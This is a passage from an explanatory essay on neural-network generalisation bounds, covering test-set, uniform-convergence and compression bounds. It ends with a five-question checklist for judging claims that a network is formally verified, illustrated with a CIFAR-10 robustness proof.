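The same simplification applies to any ordinary test set. With 10,000 test images that played no part in training, the true error is at most 1.5 percentage points above the test error, with 99% confidence. This bound is tighter than nearly every bound above and requires no theory of neural networks. But it doesn't explain why the network does well, so a tight bound is not necessarily an explanation.

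Dziugaite argues that an explanation needs a non-vacuous bound, which is a reasonable minimum. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) adds that the bound should shrink with more data at the same rate as the real gap, and shows that several published bounds do not. The most common type of bound limits the gap for all the networks that training might produce, and the paper constructs networks that generalise well although every bound of this type is nearly vacuous for them. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) therefore turns to estimating the error from unlabelled data, which proved very precise but is an empirical technique.

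Compression bounds explain generalisation better than a test set does because they can make predictions. Qiu and colleagues' bounds improve with model size, as real performance does, even though larger models have more parameters. They also predict that repeated training on the same 100 million tokens will cause overfitting, and the bound is best after about one pass. These results support the idea that networks generalise because they learn something much simpler than their size suggests, but they don't show why training finds such simple solutions or what those solutions are.

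Like the bounds from compact proofs, all of these limit averages, so they do not rule out rare disasters.

### Reading a claimed guarantee

Someone who encounters a claim that a network is "verified" can ask five questions. Murray's CIFAR-10 result shows what good answers look like.

1. Which object does the theorem cover? It may be a compressed copy, a student model or one part of a larger system. Here it is the complete network with its actual 32-bit weights, but not the camera or any software that prepares the images.
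2. Which inputs does it cover? Here they are all images within a distance of 0.141 from a test image that passed the check. About 33% of test images passed with the extra measurements, but only 27.5% passed and also had the right label. The rest are robustly wrong.
3. Which arithmetic does it assume? This one assumes 32-bit numbers with standard rounding. The error limits hold for any order of addition, although the computer-checked proof covers only one order. Some software, including TensorFlow's 32-bit mode, replaces extremely small numbers with zero, and the extension to that case exists only on paper.
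4. What else does it assume? The proof, written in the proof assistant Rocq, relies on a few standard facts about matrices as axioms. For a generalisation bound, the assumption to look for is that new data will come from the same source as the old.
5. What did people only test? The program that issues the certificates is written in Python, and nobody has proved it correct. Murray checked that its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the results of the earlier verified program, and audited the new parts by hand.
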